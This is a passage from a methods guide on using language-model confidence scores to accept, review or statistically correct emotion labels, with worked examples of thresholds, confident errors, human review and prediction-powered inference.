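| EmoCaliber | 55.0% | 0.136 | 0.228 | 0.71 |

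Most of the improvement in calibration came before the third stage. EmoCaliber's confidence was much closer to its accuracy than GPT-5's was, but it was only slightly better at separating right labels from wrong ones. Giving every picture in a label set the same confidence would produce a Brier score of about 0.220, slightly better than EmoCaliber's. The training therefore mostly corrected the level of the confidence scores, which are still of limited use for identifying the pictures the model got wrong.

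Some of the benefit carried over to three datasets that were not in the training data. On these, EmoCaliber had an ECE of 0.122 and GPT-5 had 0.194, at almost the same accuracy (50.4% and 50.6%). On the simpler task of choosing between positive and negative, GPT-5 had better confidence scores on all three measures.

EmoCaliber was fine-tuned on 143,446 labelled pictures, so it is no longer a zero-shot annotator. Its results don't show what a researcher would get by simply asking for confidence in a prompt. The zero-shot results for Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-5 are the relevant ones, and both models were heavily overconfident.

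## Using the scores to accept, review or correct labels

Researchers can accept a model's label, ask a person to review it, or leave it alone and correct only the totals. To choose, they need to know how often the model is wrong on their own texts, because accuracy and calibration vary too much between datasets for published scores to settle it. A workable order is:

1. Draw a random sample of the texts and have people label it without seeing the model's answers.
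2. Measure how well the model agrees with them on each emotion, and whether it uses any emotion too often or too rarely.
3. Test whether labels with higher confidence are right more often.
4. If they are, choose a confidence threshold on half of the sample and check it on the other half.
5. Accept the labels above the threshold, review the others, and use the random sample to correct the totals.

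### The labelled sample

The sample has to be random because all the later figures depend on it resembling the full collection. The people who label it need the same question and label set as the model, and they should answer before they see the model's label, since a plausible label can sway them. With at least three people per text, researchers can also measure human disagreement and run the alternative annotator test.

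The sample size depends on the rarest emotion that matters to the study. If 2% of texts express fear, a sample of 500 contains about ten of them. A model that found seven of the ten could have a true recall between roughly 40% and 90%. Researchers can add a random sample of the texts the model labelled fear, which shows how many of those labels are right but not how many fearful texts the model missed. When they combine the two samples, they have to weight each text by 1 divided by its chance of selection, or fear will look more common than it is.

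A team can use the results for each emotion to decide whether to accept or review some labels, without any confidence score. In Bommana and colleagues' scenes, 95% of GPT-5.5's gratitude labels were right but only 42% of its relief labels. A team with results like these could accept the gratitude labels and review all the relief labels.

### Choosing a threshold

A coverage-accuracy curve shows what a confidence threshold gains and costs. Coverage is the share of labels at or above the threshold, and accuracy is the share of those labels that are right. Suppose that people label 400 texts, and the first 200 give these results:

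| Lowest confidence accepted | Labels accepted | Right | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 200 | 140 | 100% | 70% |
| 70 | 150 | 117 | 75% | 78% |
| 80 | 110 | 92 | 55% | 84% |
| 90 | 60 | 54 | 30% | 90% |

Accuracy rises with the threshold, so the confidence scores help somewhat to distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. If they didn't, accuracy would stay near 70% at every threshold. A team that wants at least 80% accuracy would choose a threshold of 80, which accepts the most labels while meeting the target.

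The 84% is probably a little too high, because the team chose the threshold after seeing the results and may have picked one that did well by chance. The second half of the sample gives a fairer figure. Suppose 104 of its labels have a confidence of at least 80 and 81 of these are right. That is 78%, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 86%. The team can accept this or raise the threshold. But if it keeps trying thresholds on the second half until one passes, it will need a third sample to check the result.

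To measure an accuracy of about 85% to within five points, researchers need about 200 labels above the confidence threshold. If only a quarter of the labels are that confident, they need a random sample of about 800 texts, or a smaller one plus extra texts drawn at random from those whose labels are above the threshold.

The scores don't have to be well calibrated to help decide which labels to accept or review, but they do have to vary. Most of the language models Ibrahim and Zaki tested used only a few round numbers. If 40% of a model's labels have a confidence of exactly 85, no threshold can separate the right labels in that group from the wrong ones.

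### How accurate the confident labels are

Ibrahim and Zaki measured how many labels had a confidence of at least 0.9, and how many of those were right, on 15 social-science tasks that include emotion. These are the medians over the tasks:

| Model | Share of labels at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 86% |
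| Jev (decision model) | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 64% |

Fable's confident labels were accurate enough for most purposes, but they left about four fifths of the texts on a typical task for someone else to label. (The two columns are separate medians, so a model's share and its accuracy may come from different tasks.)

A single threshold also makes cautious models look better than they are. Opus 5's confident labels were more accurate than Gemini 3.8 Flash's, but Gemini had nearly three times as many. The area under the coverage-accuracy curve, which averages accuracy across coverage levels, was about the same for Opus 5 (0.783) and Gemini (0.795). Comparing models at the same coverage is therefore fairer than comparing them at the same stated confidence.

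### Confident errors

The medians hide one severe failure. On the empathy task, Jev gave 78% of the replies a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 38% of those labels were right, compared with 37% of all its labels. The published figures show what would happen if people reviewed every label below 0.9 and always gave the reference label:

| | Emotion tweets | Empathy replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before review, out of 498 | 252 | 313 |
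| Share of texts that people review | 55% | 22% |
| Share of the wrong labels that they correct | 74% | 23% |
| Accuracy after review | 87% | 52% |

Jev's confidence scores are clearly better than random selection for choosing which emotion tweets to review. Reviewing a random 55% of the tweets would correct about 55% of the errors. On empathy, the scores do no better than random selection.

A team that reviewed only the low-confidence labels could easily miss this. About two thirds of the low-confidence empathy labels were wrong, so the reviewers would find many errors and might conclude that the threshold was working, but they would never see the roughly 240 errors above it. Every review therefore also needs a random sample of the confident labels. Even if reviewers check 100 confident labels and find no errors, the true error rate among them could still be about 3%.

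Discarding low-confidence texts instead of reviewing them can change the proportions of emotions in a collection. Suppose a collection has 100 joyful texts and 100 angry ones, and the model is confident about 80 of the joyful texts but only 40 of the angry ones. If researchers keep only the confident labels, joy rises from half of the collection to two thirds, even if every label is right. The texts they keep are also the easier ones, so a classifier tested on them will seem more accurate than it would be on the full collection.

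Having people review the low-confidence texts avoids this skew, but it means that people label some texts and the model labels the rest. If the model is less confident about one group's writing, people will label more of that group's texts. A difference in anger between two groups could then come partly from who did the labelling.

### Who reviews the rest

Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that if people reviewed all of Jev's labels scored below 0.9, accuracy on the median task would reach 94%. Much of that accuracy would come from the reviewers, who would label about 62% of the texts and are assumed to be always right. At 5 cents per label, the review would cost $31 per 1,000 texts, compared with $50 for labelling everything by hand.

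A second model is a cheaper reviewer. When Ibrahim and Zaki sent Jev's labels that scored below 0.8 to Gemini 3.8 Flash, median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. Sending labels that scored below 0.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 63.9%, compared with 62.2% for Haiku alone, at 27% of the cost. This approach leaves Jev's confident errors uncorrected. It wouldn't have fixed the empathy labels either, because Jev and Gemini both labelled about 85% of the replies as having no exploration.

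Features of the text might also help reviewers choose which labels to check. In Niu and colleagues' blind comparison, evaluators were less likely to prefer GPT-4's labels on texts with more question words, prepositions, references to the future and mentions of other users. Niu and colleagues chose the ten most promising of 78 features and then tested them on the same 990 texts, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. A team could check for them in its own labelled sample with little extra work.

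### GPT-4 as an assistant to human annotators

Niu and colleagues also tested two ways of using GPT-4 to help annotators instead of replacing them. In the first, they had GPT-4 shorten the label list for each Reddit comment. They asked it whether each of 30 emotions was possibly present and told it to answer yes when in doubt. Annotators then chose only from the remaining emotions.

| | 11 emotions | 30 emotions | 30 emotions, shortened by GPT-4 |
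|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per comment | 18 | 25 | 17 |
| Comments on which annotators felt restricted | 34% | 12% | 14% |
| Agreement between annotators (Jaccard index) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

GPT-4 removed more than 70% of the options but kept 90% of the labels that another group of annotators had chosen from the full list. Annotators therefore worked about as fast as with 11 emotions and felt almost as free as with 30. The rise in agreement is less meaningful, because people agree more often when they have fewer options.

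The missing 10% matters if GPT-4 tends to omit the same emotions, since annotators can't choose a label that is no longer on the list. Researchers also shouldn't use these labels to test GPT-4, because it had already removed some of the answers that would have shown its errors.

In the second method, Niu and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter existing training data. They dropped every GoEmotions comment for which GPT-4 and the human annotators had no label in common, which cut the training set from 42,287 comments to 16,592. They then trained two small models, BERT and DistilBERT, on the full set, the filtered set and a random set of the same size as the filtered one. These are the results on the original human test labels, with average recall giving every emotion equal weight:

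| Training set | BERT, F1 | BERT, average recall | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42,287 comments | 47.2 | 46.5 | 43.4 | 40.1 |
| 16,592 filtered comments | 44.2 | 49.9 | 43.6 | 47.2 |
| 16,592 random comments | 44.2 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 39.6 |

Filtering improved recall for both models, but it lowered BERT's F1 score by three points and left DistilBERT's almost unchanged. The models trained on filtered data found more of the emotions that people had labelled, but probably also gave more wrong labels. Niu and colleagues conclude only that the filtered set led to better performance. That is true on the filtered test set, where BERT's F1 rose from 57.8 to 62.0, but that set contains only comments on which GPT-4 and people at least partly agreed.

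The filter also removed 61% of the comments, and it can't show whether GPT-4 or the annotators made the mistake. In the blind comparison, about a third of the votes on disputed GoEmotions comments favoured the human labels, so the filter probably discards many good ones. Asking another person to label the disputed comments would cost more but would keep the difficult texts in the collection.

### Sound totals from imperfect labels

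Many studies need only the total, such as the share of posts that express anger. Researchers can then leave individual errors in place and use the labelled sample to correct the sum. The main method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, extended with an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the other texts − model's share in the sample)

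The part in brackets compares the share of texts the model labels as angry in the sample with the share in the other texts. Suppose people find anger in 11% of the sample, while the model reports it in 18% of the sample and 17% of the other texts. The sample seems to be slightly angrier than the rest of the collection, so the human figure should come down a little. With a weight of 1, which is the plain version of the method, the corrected share is 10%. It stays at 11% if the weight is 0, because the model's labels are then ignored. The model's over-reporting of anger cancels out because it affects both model shares equally.

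The weight determines how precise the result is. Take the model from the earlier example, which labels 17% of texts as anger when the true share is 10% (8% correctly and 9% falsely). People check 500 random texts and the model labels 10,000 more. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that comes from the luck of the sample:

| Method | Standard error | Hand-labelled texts needed for the same precision |
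|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 1.3 points | 500 |
| Plain correction (λ = 1) | 1.5 points | About 400 |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.43) | 1.1 points | About 710 |

The model's 10,000 labels alone would have a standard error of only 0.4 points, but around an estimate that is 7 points too high.

Plain correction is less precise here than ignoring the model altogether. The human labels have a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so their standard error is √(0.09 / 500), or 1.3 points. Plain correction depends on the difference between the human and model labels, which is −1 for the 9% of false alarms, +1 for the 2% of texts where the model misses anger, and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.11 − 0.07² ≈ 0.105. The model's labels have a variance of 0.17 × 0.83 ≈ 0.141, so the standard error is:

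√(0.105 / 500 + 0.141 / 10,000) ≈ 0.015

The model mislabels 11% of the texts, but only 10% express anger, so marking every text as "not angry" would produce fewer errors than using the model's labels. This can easily happen with rare emotions, even when accuracy looks high.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a formula for the best weight, where n is the number of checked texts and N the number of other texts:

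λ = covariance of human and model labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of model labels)

The covariance is the share of texts that both label as anger minus the share expected by chance, or 0.08 − 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.063. The weight is 0.063 / (1.05 × 0.141), or about 0.43. In practice, researchers estimate these quantities from the labelled texts. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' simulations, the tuned version was essentially never worse than either human labels alone or plain correction.

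*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) points out that the best weight is closely related to the correlation between the human and model labels. Here that correlation is about 0.56, which limits how much the model can help. Even with unlimited model labels, the standard error would stay at about 1.1 points, so a better prompt or more checked texts would help more than a larger collection.

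If each text has exactly one label, all the emotions need the same weight, because with separate weights the corrected shares might not add up to 100%. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) uses a single weight across its categories for this reason.

### Relationships as well as shares

Other studies ask what anger is related to, such as whether new members of a forum write angrier posts than older ones. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning for such questions. In its simplest form, an unchecked text keeps the model's label, and a checked text gets a corrected one:

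corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of being checked

Suppose people check one text in 20 and find no anger (0) in a text that the model labelled as anger (1). Its corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05, or −19. This value offsets the 19 similar errors that researchers would expect among the unchecked texts, but it is meaningless as a description of the text itself. The corrected labels are right on average, so researchers can use them in a regression.

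The method had little bias on 18 social-science tasks, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But it needs the whole collection at the start, and researchers can't use it to identify which individual labels are right.

### Checking uncertain texts more often

Both methods work with a simple random sample. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues instead use the model's stated confidence to choose which texts people check. They train a small program to predict the model's squared error from its confidence, and update it after every 50 to 100 new human labels. A text's chance of being checked is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, so a text with four times the predicted squared error is twice as likely to be checked. Dividing by that chance, as in the formula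 above, keeps the result unbiased, and a tuned weight limits the harm from bad model labels.

They tested this with GPT-4o and 500 human labels. In the table, a gain of 30% means that the 500 labels were as informative as 650 human labels alone. The last column shows how often a 90% confidence interval from GPT-4o's labels alone contained the true value:

| Quantity | Gain with random checks | Gain with confidence-driven checks | GPT-4o alone |
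|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | −17% | +30% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | −8% | +319% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and agreement in global warming headlines | +14% | +103% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +21% | +30% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +61% | +64% | 90% |

The headline task shows most clearly why model labels shouldn't be used without correction. GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on headlines than on the other two tasks, but its labels reversed the direction of the link, and none of the 100 intervals contained the true value. Even when a model agrees well with people on individual texts, a study's conclusion can be wrong if the model's errors are related to what the study compares.

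The gains are weaker evidence for the value of confidence scores. The version with random checks used a fixed weight of 1, while the confidence-driven version used a tuned weight, so the comparison combines the effects of tuning the weight and using confidence to choose the checks. In the anger example, tuning the weight turns a loss of about 20% into a gain of about 42% without any confidence scores. Estimating the two political shares is the task most similar to counting emotions, and confidence-driven checks added only 9 and 3 percentage points to the gains there.

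Gligorić and colleagues say in their abstract that the safeguard keeps results at least as accurate as human labels alone, but they acknowledge in their discussion that badly chosen checks can make the results less accurate than that. The risk is greatest when texts that the model labels confidently but wrongly have a tiny chance of being checked, because the few that people do check then get enormous corrections. Learning to predict errors from the model's actual errors reduces this risk. If confidence is uninformative, as Jev's was on empathy, the predicted errors should be roughly equal across texts and the checks close to random. For a first project, a random sample with a tuned weight is simpler and loses little accuracy.

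### What a paper should report

Readers need the full prompt, including the order of the labels and the wording of the intensity and confidence questions. They also need the settings, the dates of the runs and the exact model version, not just the product name. Ibrahim and Zaki, for example, give Jev's version as "jev-1.13-20260917".

The paper should state how many texts people labelled, how the researchers chose them and how many people labelled each one. It should give precision, recall and the number of texts for every emotion, alongside the agreement among the human annotators. It should also count refusals and invalid answers.

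If the study uses confidence scores, it should include a calibration plot made from texts not used to choose the threshold. The plot shows stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct labels on the vertical axis, so a well-calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Ibrahim and Zaki draw larger points for groups with more labels and leave out groups of fewer than ten labels. Publishing the individual human and model labels with their scores would let other researchers redraw the plot for each emotion or try a different threshold.
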